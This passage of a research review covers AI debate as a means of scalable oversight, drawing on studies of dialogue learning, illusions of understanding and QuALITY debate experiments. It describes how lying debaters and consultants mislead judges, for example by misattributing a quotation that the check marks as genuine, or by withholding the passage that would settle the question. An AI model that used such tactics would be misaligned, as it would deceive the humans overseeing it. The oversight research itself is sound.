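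Weaker students may not always benefit, either. *Interaction Effects Between Learner Characteristics and Dialogue Format* (Watanabe, Kumoi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Ding and colleagues that compared monologues with dialogues in which the pupil made errors. Only the higher-performing students learned more from the dialogues. Observers may need some prior knowledge to understand why something is a mistake.

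When Muller asked students about the videos, they called the lecture "clear", "concise" and "easy to understand" and the dialogue "confusing", according to THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015). They also reported putting more mental effort into the dialogue, after which their scores roughly doubled to almost 12 out of 26. In a 2011 video about this research, Muller said that a lecture containing only correct information can leave students more confident in their misconceptions. They hear the familiar words "force" and "gravity" and do not notice that the lecturer is contradicting what they believe.

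If the same happens with debates, judges' ratings will be a poor guide to which format they learn the most from. A judge might prefer a single consultant who presents a smooth case, but learn more from a confusing debate. However, a debate could also be confusing simply because the arguments are bad.

### Opposing views on a political question

Deanna Kuhn and colleagues at Columbia University's Teachers College chose a political question that had no trusted answer. In *Mere exposure to dialogic framing enriches argumentive thinking* (Kuhn and Modrek, 2021), 60 college students read about United States immigration policy. Some read a dialogue between two people who disagreed, and others read a separate statement by each person. The students then wrote their own views without the text in front of them. Those who had read the dialogue wrote richer arguments.

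Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024), in *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse*, repeated the comparison with actors on video. An interviewer approached adults in parks and outside coffee shops and showed 70 of them one of two videos, each under five minutes long. In both videos, Ben argues that illegal immigrants should be sent back and Sam argues that they should be allowed to stay. In one they talk to each other, while in the other each speaks alone and makes nearly the same points. The interviewer then asked what should happen to people whose parents had brought them into the country illegally as children. Hardly anyone wanted to send them back, so Kuhn and colleagues continued only with those who wanted to let them stay.

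| Participants' explanations of their view | No video | Separate statements | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 98 | 138 | 186 |
| Discussed both options | 25% | 29% | 46% |
| Connected reasons for opposite sides | 4% | 6% | 20% |
| Commented on the issue as a whole | 33% | 26% | 54% |

A participant who connected opposing reasons might point out that illegal immigrants break the law by staying but that the country benefits from having them. A comment on the whole issue might be that illegal immigration "is a problem that is not so clear cut."

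The dialogue's advantage over separate statements is less certain than it appears in the table. Kuhn and colleagues compared the 46% of dialogue watchers who discussed both options with all the other groups combined, including people who had seen no video. Both options were discussed by 16 of the 35 people who watched the dialogue and 10 of the 35 who watched the separate statements, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The difference in comments on the issue as a whole is statistically significant when these two groups are compared directly (p = 0.019). People who had watched the dialogue also talked for longer, which gave them more opportunity to mention the other side.

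Kuhn and colleagues counted the considerations that people raised but did not score whether they were true. Someone who comes to see a case for both sides on immigration has probably learned something. But in a debate about a factual question, a judge who began with the right answer and ended up thinking that both sides had a point would have moved further from the truth, and Kuhn's coders would have given that judge a higher score.

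Ben and Sam were also more cooperative than debaters. They acknowledged partial agreement, tried to establish exactly what they disagreed about and looked for a solution. A debater whose reward depends on winning has little reason to do any of this. Some of the richer thinking may have come from watching two people take each other's points seriously, and a debate might not have the same effect.

Results from the control groups suggest that asking judges questions to make them think harder may backfire. One group answered yes-or-no questions before explaining their view, such as whether the young people's parents or grandparents should be allowed to stay too. Only 4% discussed both options, compared with 25% of those who explained their view first. Having to construct both sides may work better. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Imagining Dialogue Can Boost Critical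 Thinking*, Zavala and Kuhn had students write about political candidates, either as a script for a television discussion or as an essay. Only 20% of the script writers made a claim without evidence, compared with 60% of the essay writers. However, these students did far more than a judge does when reading someone else's debate.

### Language models as the speakers

Language models have made it easy to produce conversations for people to watch, but few researchers have tested what viewers learn when the models argue. A small pilot study in *Heterogeneous Debate Engine* (2026) comes closest to testing this. In it, 22 university students took a position on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley away from several people but kill one other person. The students justified their position, read some AI-generated material and then justified their position again.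 They also took a short quiz meant to test whether they could apply what they had learned to new problems.

Five students read a debate between agents that represented opposed schools of philosophy. A score for the complexity of their arguments rose by 2.20 points on average, and they got 55% on the quiz. Seven others read a debate between agents with similar basic assumptions. Their complexity score fell by 0.29, and they got 25% on the quiz. The remaining ten read the output of a single model. Those who read an ordinary chatbot's output gained 0.20 in complexity and got 10% on the quiz, while those whose model could look up source texts gained 0.40 and got 15%. With groups this small, one or two unusually able students could account for much of the difference, so the result is only weak evidence that opposed speakers teach more than like-minded ones.

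The single model with source texts changed students' positions more than any other material, although its readers did poorly on the quiz. It also presented Kant's ethics as a defence of pulling the lever, which contradicts Kant's views, and none of the students noticed. An opposing debater would have had a reason to point out the error, which is the main argument for debate. The pilot did not test this argument, because nobody put the same error into a debate to see whether the other side would catch it.

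Two larger studies of AI-written lessons in Japanese high schools relied on pupils' own reports of their learning. In *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models*, Kumoi, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave 245 pupils one lesson read by a single synthetic voice and another in which an expert answered a novice's questions. The pupils rated the two formats about the same on nine of 12 measures. They felt more confident in their understanding after the dialogue, but found it harder work for reasons unrelated to the subject. They took no test to check whether their confidence was justified.

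Watanabe and colleagues showed 222 pupils three kinds of AI-written dialogue. In one, two students corrected each other's misunderstandings. In another, a teacher talked with a student, and in the third, an expert talked with a knowledgeable host. Pupils gave the dialogue between the expert and the host the lowest overall rating. But each format covered a different topic, so the pupils may have been rating the topic. The expert and the host also did not disagree, so their low rating is only weak evidence about debates between two experts.

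### When nobody gives the answer

In the physics videos, and apparently in the experiments by D'Mello and colleagues, observers heard the correct answer before the final test. In Kuhn's experiments, there was no agreed answer. Observers in these studies never had to settle a factual dispute alone, as a debate judge must. The implications for debate depend on why the disagreement helped.

People probably think harder after watching a disagreement even if nobody reveals the answer. Kuhn's participants gave longer and more connected explanations after a dialogue that nobody had settled. But people who think hard about a question will also find better reasons for a wrong conclusion. Suppose 100 judges think carefully about a debate and 75 side with the honest debater. If effort helps people absorb whichever explanation they accept, those 75 will understand the right answer better, and the other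 25 will have a more detailed case for the wrong one. If a tutor then gave the answer, the 25 would go back to look for their mistake, but without a tutor, the effort may only make them harder to correct.

Stating an observer's mistake in order to correct it is less reliable when the observer has no reason to trust the speaker. The refuting lecture worked in part because students had good reason to believe a physics lecturer who called something a misconception. A lying debater can call a true claim a misconception, for example by saying "It is a common misconception that nothing pushes the ball upward." A judge who already believes in the upward force will find this easy to accept. Muller and colleagues mention a related problem from earlier research, in which some students found support for their wrong ideas in texts meant to refute them, either because the refutation was not direct enough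 or because the students lacked the reading skills to follow it.

The tutor's questions in the juggling dialogue are more promising because they appeal to things the observer can check. The tutor first asks why the ball does not keep doing what it was doing at the top, if the two forces are equal there. The student replies that they balance only for a split second. This is a fair answer, since a fading force would balance gravity only for an instant, and a debater defending the wrong view could stop there and look like the winner. The tutor then asks whether it makes sense that the hand can push the ball after letting go of it. An observer can see this difficulty without trusting the tutor. But the student still wonders how the ball can be rising if no force is pushing it up. A lying debater will present this thought as proof, instead of asking the tutor about it as a pupil who wants to learn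 would. The honest debater must then explain that a moving object needs no force to keep it moving, which is the idea beginners find hardest to believe.

Pointing out a mistake can therefore help a debate judge when the argument leads to something the judge already knows or can check. It helps much less when the judge would have to accept an unfamiliar principle from one of two speakers who contradict each other. The judge then has no trusted speaker to settle the matter, as Muller's students had. Evidence the judge can inspect, such as a quotation from a document, could partly make up for this.

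A variation on the experiment by D'Mello and colleagues would separate these explanations. Two equal groups of learners would hear the agents disagree, but only one would hear the correct answer afterwards. A control group would hear the agents agree on the correct answer from the start. Everyone would then look for flaws in new case studies. If the learners who never heard the answer still did better than the control group, the disagreement itself would have taught them something. The experimenters should also report separate scores for learners who sided with the wrong agent, since that group could get worse even if the average improved.

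## Experiments on feeling that one has understood

A judge with no trusted speaker to turn to must decide alone when a question is clear enough for a verdict. Often the judge has only their own feeling of having understood to go on. Psychologists have compared this feeling with what people can actually explain, do or remember, and found that the two often don't match. None of the experiments below involved a debate, but in several, people followed a skilled performance without taking part, as a debate judge does.

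### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil showed that people think they can explain everyday things better than they can, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell when they rated their understanding again.

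People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests this may be because people asked how a device works answer the easier question of whether they can use it. A debate judge could make a similar mistake, because knowing who won each exchange is easier than knowing why the answer is true, and the two may feel alike.

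Trying to explain how one thing works can also lower people's ratings of how well they understand other things. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and then rate all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell (t(239) = −4.62, or about 0.3 standard deviations of the change in ratings). Across three experiments, ratings also fell for things that people had not explained. After trying to explain a zipper, for instance, people said they knew less about how snow forms. The effect is therefore less specific than the usual interpretation, which is that people who try to explain a zipper discover gaps in what they know about zippers.

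People also tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question, whatever they do before answering it again. In their second and third experiments, with 327 and 264 participants, Meyers and colleagues therefore added control groups who explained nothing. More people dropped out of some conditions than others, which could have distorted the comparison, although the effect was smaller in the experiment where dropout was more uneven.

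This makes it less certain that asking judges to explain their verdicts would help. Explaining might lead all judges to rate their own understanding lower, including those who had understood the debate. If 100 judges each lower their rating from six to four, their supervisor still cannot tell which of them understood. The supervisor could tell only if ratings fell less for judges who understood than for those who did not.

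### Watching a performance

In the first experiment in *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018), 1,003 people rated their chances of pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes, on a scale from one to seven. People who had watched a video of the trick once gave an average rating of 3.12, and those who had watched it 20 times gave 3.91. In three further experiments, participants watched a video once or 20 times, and Kardas and O'Brien compared predictions with real attempts. The same people made the predictions and the attempts in two of these experiments, but the darts experiment used different people for each.

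| Task | Predicted, 1 viewing | Predicted, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (points out of 100) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalking (raters' score, 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze (% match) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

For every skill tested, repeated viewing raised people's predictions of how well they would perform but did not significantly improve their performance. Kardas and O'Brien argue that viewers learn which steps to take but not how the steps feel. In a later experiment, people who had watched someone juggle lowered their estimates of their own progress after simply holding the pins.

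Judges do not have to perform a physical skill, and most of them read transcripts. Reading rather than watching may protect them. In the tablecloth experiment, people who spent 60 seconds with written instructions rated their chances hardly any higher than people who spent five seconds (3.14 against 3.01). But this result may not apply to explanations. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites a comparison of physics explanations in which people who read a text and people who watched a video learned equally well and were equally convinced that they had understood.

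### Smooth lectures and hard classes

Lectures are closer to debate, because the audience has to follow an argument. Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney (2013) showed students one of two short videos of an instructor explaining the same scientific idea. In one, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the same instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who had seen the fluent version expected to remember more but did not remember significantly more.

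Longer lectures have produced less consistent results. *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, by Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, used a 22-minute lecture delivered confidently or hesitantly. Students rated the confident instructor more highly, but they were not consistently more confident about their own learning. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, found the effect its title describes. *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, by Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), found that a fluent lecturer can also improve what students learn, in which case students who feel they have learned more are right. So delivery reliably affects what people think of the speaker, but less reliably affects how well they think they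 have understood.

Deslauriers and four colleagues varied what students did in class instead of the speaker's manner. They taught a physics course at Harvard in the usual way for 11 weeks. In the 12th week, they randomly assigned half the students to a polished lecture and the other half to a class where students worked on problems. The halves swapped for the next class. Both formats covered the same content. After each class, students took a test and rated their agreement with statements about their learning, such as that they had learned a great deal. Students in the active class scored higher on the test but felt that they had learned less. Both differences were roughly half a standard deviation. According to Harvard University (2019), Deslauriers described actual and felt learning as "strongly anticorrelated".

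The Australian National University's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning* lists the researchers' three reasons: a lecture flows more smoothly than a class full of people struggling with problems, beginners judge their own learning poorly, and students may not realise that struggle is a sign that the method is working.

People's sense of how much they have learned is not always misleading, however. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar pattern in ordinary courses, where 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which each student tried both formats, medical students felt they learned more in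 the active sessions. These students had already finished a degree and a year of medical school, and may have been better at judging their own progress. If experience explains the difference, professional judges might become harder to mislead with a smooth presentation than members of the public recruited for an hour.

### Feeling that one understands because others do

People can feel that they understand something better without receiving an explanation. In four experiments, Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, described invented natural phenomena to people, such as a new kind of glowing rock. They told some people that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not yet understand it. Nobody read an explanation, but people rated their own understanding higher if they had been told that scientists understood the phenomenon. In the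 second experiment, this effect disappeared when the scientists were said to be keeping their explanation secret.

The effect is also small. Brown University (2016) reported that most participants did not feel that they fully understood the phenomena in any condition. The first experiment had 69 participants. But later work supports the effect. In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan thought a more collectivist culture might make a difference, but they found the effect in China too.

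A debate seems to meet the conditions for this effect, because the judge knows that two capable systems have studied the question, and the judge can read their explanations. After a debate about a proof in quantum computing, the judge might feel better informed partly because the systems clearly know the subject. The debaters' disagreement could weaken the effect, since they cannot both be right, but the judge may still think that one of them understands the question and that its explanation is available to read.

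### Explanations written by language models

Language models produce fluent text about almost anything, so they could create these feelings on a much larger scale. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's uncertainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

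That experiment measured trust in an answer. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) also asked people how well they felt they understood. Participants looked at charts meant to show how an AI system had reached its decisions, with or without a language model's explanation of the chart. In a validation sample of 63 people, the explanations raised ratings of understanding by 0.43 points and ratings of trust by 0.30. A statistical analysis attributed 0.25 of the 0.30 to the increase in felt understanding. This suggests that people trusted the AI system more because they felt they understood it, but they reported both feelings in the same survey, so those who came to trust the system for some other reason might also have said they understood it.

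To find out whether such feelings are justified, researchers have to test people as well. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly assigned 85 people, most of them students, to one of four versions of a chatbot. One was a standard chatbot, another prompted users to reflect through explanations presented as if from their future selves, a third challenged them with counterpoints, and the fourth gave hints instead of answers. In the first task, participants used the chatbot to learn about an academic concept. They then rated their understanding from one to five and answered an open question, which a researcher marked out of three.

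Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 and scored 1.90. Users of the future-self version rated theirs lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. As percentages of each scale's range, the first group rated its understanding at 91% and scored 63%, while the second rated its understanding at 83% and scored 79%. This conversion is crude because nobody knows what score a rating of five should correspond to.

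Differences in test scores on this task were not statistically significant (p = 0.156 across the four groups). Participants were also told to keep using the chatbot until they felt that they understood the concept, within a limit of six to eight minutes, so high ratings were almost guaranteed. Still, the result shows that people who stop when they feel ready may stop too soon, and a judge who decides when to end a debate runs the same risk.

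The second task was a logic puzzle about weighing coins, marked out of four. This time the scores differed significantly, and users who received hints did much better than users of the standard chatbot, who averaged 1.40 (d = 1.14, p = 0.002). The chatbot ran on Llama 4 Maverick, which is far behind current models, so some users may have failed because it gave them poor help. A better model would probably raise their scores, but it might also explain things more smoothly and raise their ratings just as much.

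Other studies of AI text suggest the same, but not conclusively. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than before but did worse on tests than a group using traditional study methods. *ReLay* (2026) tested 50 people on medical and scientific summaries, some written by people and some produced by an AI system that answered readers' questions. Neither the number nor the length of a person's messages predicted how much better they understood the interactive version. People who reported more familiarity with a topic tended to understand the summaries less well. However, this was one of 108 correlations between background variables and outcomes, and about five of those would look significant by chance, so it may mean nothing.

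### Ease as a sign of knowledge

Most of these results fit a single mechanism. People treat the ease with which they take in information, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign that they know the material. They feel they know more after listening to a confident lecturer or watching the same dart throw for the twentieth time, because both are easy to follow. Solving a physics problem is hard, and writing out how a zipper works is harder than recognising one, so these tasks leave people feeling that they know less.

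Sloman and Rabb's result fits less well because their participants had no explanation to process. They seem to have confused knowledge they could get with knowledge they had. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* connects this confusion with search engines and AI, and adds that people may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they believe the source is an authority. A language model could create both problems at once by giving easy-to-read text to someone who assumes there is more knowledge behind it.

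Still, ease is often a sign of understanding. People who know a language find it easier to read, and someone who understands a proof can usually go through it again quickly. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which 33 developers worked on programming tasks with and without a language model and rated how well they understood the resulting code. The researchers measured comprehension by the time developers needed for each of a series of small changes to the code, and developers who gave higher ratings needed less time. About half of the developers felt they understood the model's code as well as their own, and the rest tended to rate their understanding of it slightly lower.

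Programmers constantly find out whether they have understood a piece of code, because it fails when they haven't. People get similar feedback about capital cities and cooking, where Rozenblit and Keil found smaller illusions of understanding. They rarely get it about zippers, because a person can use one for a lifetime without knowing how it works. Even brief experience with a task can help, as when viewers held the juggling pins. So people's sense of how well they understand something should be most accurate when they have recently tried to use what they know, and when differences in how easy things feel come from their own knowledge rather than from how the material is presented.

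Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* questions whether artificial changes in how easy a text is to read would harm real studying. It recommends that researchers look at realistic differences, such as those between lecturers. This is a fair objection to some of the laboratory work on typefaces, but training can change how debaters write. If judges reward arguments that are easy to follow, both sides will learn to write them, whether or not their explanations are true, and ease will become a weaker sign that the judge has understood.

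### Two predictions for debate

These findings lead to opposite predictions about adding a second speaker. One is that a second fluent speaker might strengthen the illusion of understanding. A judge who has followed two smooth accounts may feel thoroughly informed, partly because people usually think that looking into a matter properly means hearing both sides. If so, judges would rate their understanding higher after a debate than after a consultancy of the same length, but would do no better on new questions.

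Alternatively, open contradiction might break the illusion of understanding. A judge who found the first account obvious then reads a claim that one of its steps is false. If the judge tries to defend that step and can't, the debate has exposed a gap in their understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil's request for an explanation did. Judges' ratings of their own understanding would then fall after a debate, or at least rise less than after a consultancy, and would match their performance on new questions more closely.

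To compare the predictions, an experimenter could measure how much a format inflates felt understanding:

inflation = (change in felt understanding) − (change in tested understanding),

where each change is the difference from a group that saw no arguments, in standard deviations. Suppose a consultant raises felt understanding by 0.5 and tested understanding by 0.2, an inflation of 0.3. If a debate raised them by 0.8 and 0.2, the illusion would have doubled to 0.6. If it raised both by 0.2, the illusion would have disappeared, although the judge would have learned no more than from the consultant.

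The evidence for either prediction is indirect. Muller's students called the physics dialogue confusing, which suggests that a second voice can make people less sure of themselves. But the learners studied by D'Mello and colleagues reported hardly any more confusion when the agents contradicted each other, and the Japanese pupils studied by Kumoi and colleagues felt more confident in their understanding after a cooperative dialogue than after a monologue. The counterpoint chatbot tested by Eleftheriou and colleagues comes closest to an opponent. Its users found the work mentally demanding, yet on average they still rated their understanding above 4.3 out of five. They also answered, on average, only about 0.8 of the roughly 2.5 counterpoint quizzes it offered per task, and a judge can skip an objection in a transcript just as easily.

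Which prediction comes true probably depends on whether the debaters challenge each other's arguments. In a debate about whether a bridge is safe, one side might describe its strong materials and the other its heavy traffic. Both arguments are easy to follow but neither answers the other, so the judge may feel well informed without knowing whether the bridge will hold. If the second debater instead says that the first calculated the load for cars when lorries use the bridge, the judge has to reconsider something that seemed settled. This kind of debate should do more to break the illusion of understanding, provided the judge follows the objection well enough to see what it undermines.

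A judge may be confused halfway through a debate and then feel that everything makes sense after choosing a side, so an experimenter who asks for ratings of understanding only after the verdict could miss the confusion. Asking both before and after the verdict would show whether making the decision restores the feeling of understanding.

Whether contradiction breaks the illusion of understanding matters for Bowman's rule that judges should be highly confident only when they have fully satisfactory reasons. If it does, judges who have not understood will notice and can avoid reporting high confidence. Developers could then discard the uncertain verdicts, so even a debate that taught the judges nothing would be useful.

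### Confidence in a verdict is something else

Debate experiments already record how sure judges are, but a judge can be sure of a verdict without feeling that they understand it, as a patient may be when they trust a doctor. Conversely, a judge may follow every step of an argument about a ship's stability and still give each side 50% because the answer depends on the cargo's weight, which the debaters dispute.

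The small pilot with philosophical agents included a quiz on new problems, but no debate experiment seems to have asked judges to rate their understanding and then tested it on questions the debaters had not answered. Adding both would take a few minutes per judge.

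## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In the first large experiments on debate with human judges, people answered questions about stories that they had little or no chance to read. Two experiments in 2022 found that reading arguments for both answers did not help them. Two more, from 2023 and 2024, found that debate helped a great deal. All four measured the judges' verdicts rather than their understanding, but the details give some idea of what the judges learned.

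### Stories, questions and checked quotations

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the experimenters kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Michael et al. and Khan et al. used only questions that careful readers get right but most people get wrong when they have 45 seconds to look at the text.

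In these two later studies, only the debaters had the story. This stands in for the gap in knowledge between a person and a more capable AI system. Judges could not rely on what they already knew, because the stories were fictional and mostly decades old. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%.

The judge cannot see the story, so a debater can claim anything about it. Both research teams therefore marked genuine quotations for the judge. Khan and colleagues used software that compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and highlighted exact matches in green and everything else in yellow. They told judges to trust only the green quotations. Khan and colleagues say that without such a check, a lying debater could make up a different story in which their answer was true.

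The software's quotation check confirms that the words are in the story, but not who spoke them or what they meant. One published debate is about what a man called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul is looking for human flesh for a meat company, and the narrator is looking for places to send thrill-seeking tourists. The lying debater quoted the narrator's line accurately but attributed it to Paul. The honest debater objected, but kept quoting Paul's line without the preceding words, "I asked him", which would have shown who was answering whom. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, partly because the software had marked the liar's quotation as genuine.

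### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer to a question about a story, in up to 500 characters. The writers also picked one to three short supporting quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story. For some questions they saw only the story, for others they also saw the quotations, and for the rest they saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

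On about half of the questions, two separate checks had shown that the wrong answer was tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with only the story, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a survey of 91 judges, nearly a quarter said they distrusted the arguments and chose to ignore them.

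The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the false ones. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired writers to reply to the arguments. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, gave one verdict after the first arguments and another after the replies. They had up to five minutes for each verdict, could look at the story, and could abstain.

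After both rounds, judges who read the arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments so that answering paid off only when a judge was at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more, but the arguments still made little difference. Judges were right 64.7% of the time and wrong 13.3% with the arguments, and right 66.7% and wrong 13.7% without them. An experiment with 16 judges could miss a small benefit, but these results do not suggest a large one.

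### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of marked quotations. Everyone saw the correct answer after each session, and the group met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

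Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated that even people who had the story would score only about 92.5%, because some of the questions were flawed. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters and consultants. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants were much better liars, and misled the judge in 40% of the sessions in which they defended the wrong answer.

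Debate also improved calibration. The average gap between judges' final confidence and their accuracy was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. But when judges were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, judges of human debates scored −0.89 on average, including the penalty for length. This is only slightly better than the −1 they would have received for answering "50%" at once. Judges of human consultancies scored −1.24, which is worse than answering "50%" at once.

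Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, so the judges' experience and the mix of participants differed between debate and consultancy. After they allowed for differences between judges, debate's advantage was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.0487).

### Debates between AI systems

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a few months later. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They trained 30 people for a week on easier questions, showing them the correct answers, and kept 21 as judges. They chose the 21 by how often each agreed with the others and how well each explained their verdicts, because accuracy couldn't be used to choose judges for questions that nobody could check. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

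| | Human debaters, 2023 | GPT-4 debaters, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo debaters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate | 84% | 78% | 88% |
| Accuracy after consultancy | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| Accuracy with no help | not measured | not measured | 60% |

The 60% comes from a separate test with 24 other questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. Judges also did much better with a consultant than with no help, so they could evidently get useful evidence from an adviser who defended the wrong answer about half the time.

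Judges in Khan and colleagues' study tended to be underconfident after debates, and their Brier scores were better than after consultancies. They reported at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. They had practised on a calibration game for an hour or two beforehand and could report at most 95% confidence, both of which may have kept them from being overconfident.

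Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters help or harm the judge. With language models as judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants became more persuasive. Human judges were less accurate after debates when two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, replaced GPT-4 Turbo. The earlier study had similar results. When skilled people replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies, although neither change was significant by itself.

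This does not prove that persuasiveness itself helped. The less persuasive models were also worse readers, so their honest debaters may simply have found less evidence. The test with people also used different questions. And the two weaker models gave human judges very similar results, although their Elo ratings, which Khan and colleagues calculated from verdicts by AI judges, were 139 points apart. Under the formula

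expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in rating, the higher-rated model should win about 69% of debates against the other. People and AI judges therefore seem to find different things persuasive.

### Why the later debates helped

The later debates were longer, and Michael and colleagues suggest that this kept the debaters more honest. A debater who knows that the judge can always ask for another round has more reason to avoid claims that the opponent could refute. But *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that language-model judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Interaction does not seem essential either, since Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript.

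The later judges also had more practice. However, the online workers in the first experiment also saw the correct answer after every question, and they improved by only about four percentage points. They improved about equally with and without arguments, so practice at this task did not make the arguments more useful.

Access to the story explains more. Judges who could search the text and read the quotations were already right about three-quarters of the time, which left less room for arguments to help. They may also have paid little attention to the arguments because they could check the story instead. The type of comparison also matters. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone, while Khan and colleagues compared a debate full of quotations with no help at all, so their 28-point gain includes whatever the quotations contributed.

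The early and late results may therefore both show that quotations help judges most. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also gave an AI judge only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. The AI judge was most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with the arguments alone, apparently because a liar can mislead more easily in prose. In the pilot for their second experiment, Parrish and colleagues also showed people the quotations with or without the arguments before they saw the story, but used the pilot to choose judges and set time limits.

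But the amount of evidence cannot explain why debate beat consultancy. Human consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters together (402 characters against 362), and over a whole session they revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates. The important difference is who chooses the quotations. A lying consultant leaves out the passage that would settle the question, and a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Failure to get key evidence from the consultant contributed to 52% of the wrong verdicts in the 2023 study's human consultancies and 74% of those in the 2024 study's consultancies.

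The most common problem in debates was that the honest side used its evidence badly, which contributed to 46% of wrong verdicts in the first study and 67% in the second. Current models would probably choose better quotations than GPT-4 Turbo did, but they would also be better at finding misleading ones.

Debate about a hidden text is largely a way of searching it. Two debaters with opposite motives search a long story and show the judge the lines that matter, so the judge can decide after seeing only a small part of it. This would be useful for supervising an AI system that has read thousands of documents. Debate may not help much when the judge can already see everything the debaters can. When Khan and colleagues gave AI judges the same information as the debaters, debate did better than a single model working alone on only one of ten sets of test questions.

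### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

An experimenter who assigns the consultant a wrong answer half the time makes the consultant less reliable than a good AI system would be if it chose its own answer. Fabien Roger's 2024 post *Open consultancy*, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites, is about letting the AI make that choice. The figures from human consultancies show how much this could matter. Judges were right about 60% of the time when the consultant was lying. If half the consultants lied, overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. For a consultant who picks the right answer with probability q,

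judge accuracy = 0.88q + 0.60(1 − q).

This reaches 84%, the figure for debate, when q is about 0.86. If the consultant were right 95% of the time, judges would score about 87%, and a judge who always believed the consultant would score 95%. These calculations assume that judges would not trust the consultant more if they knew it was reliable.

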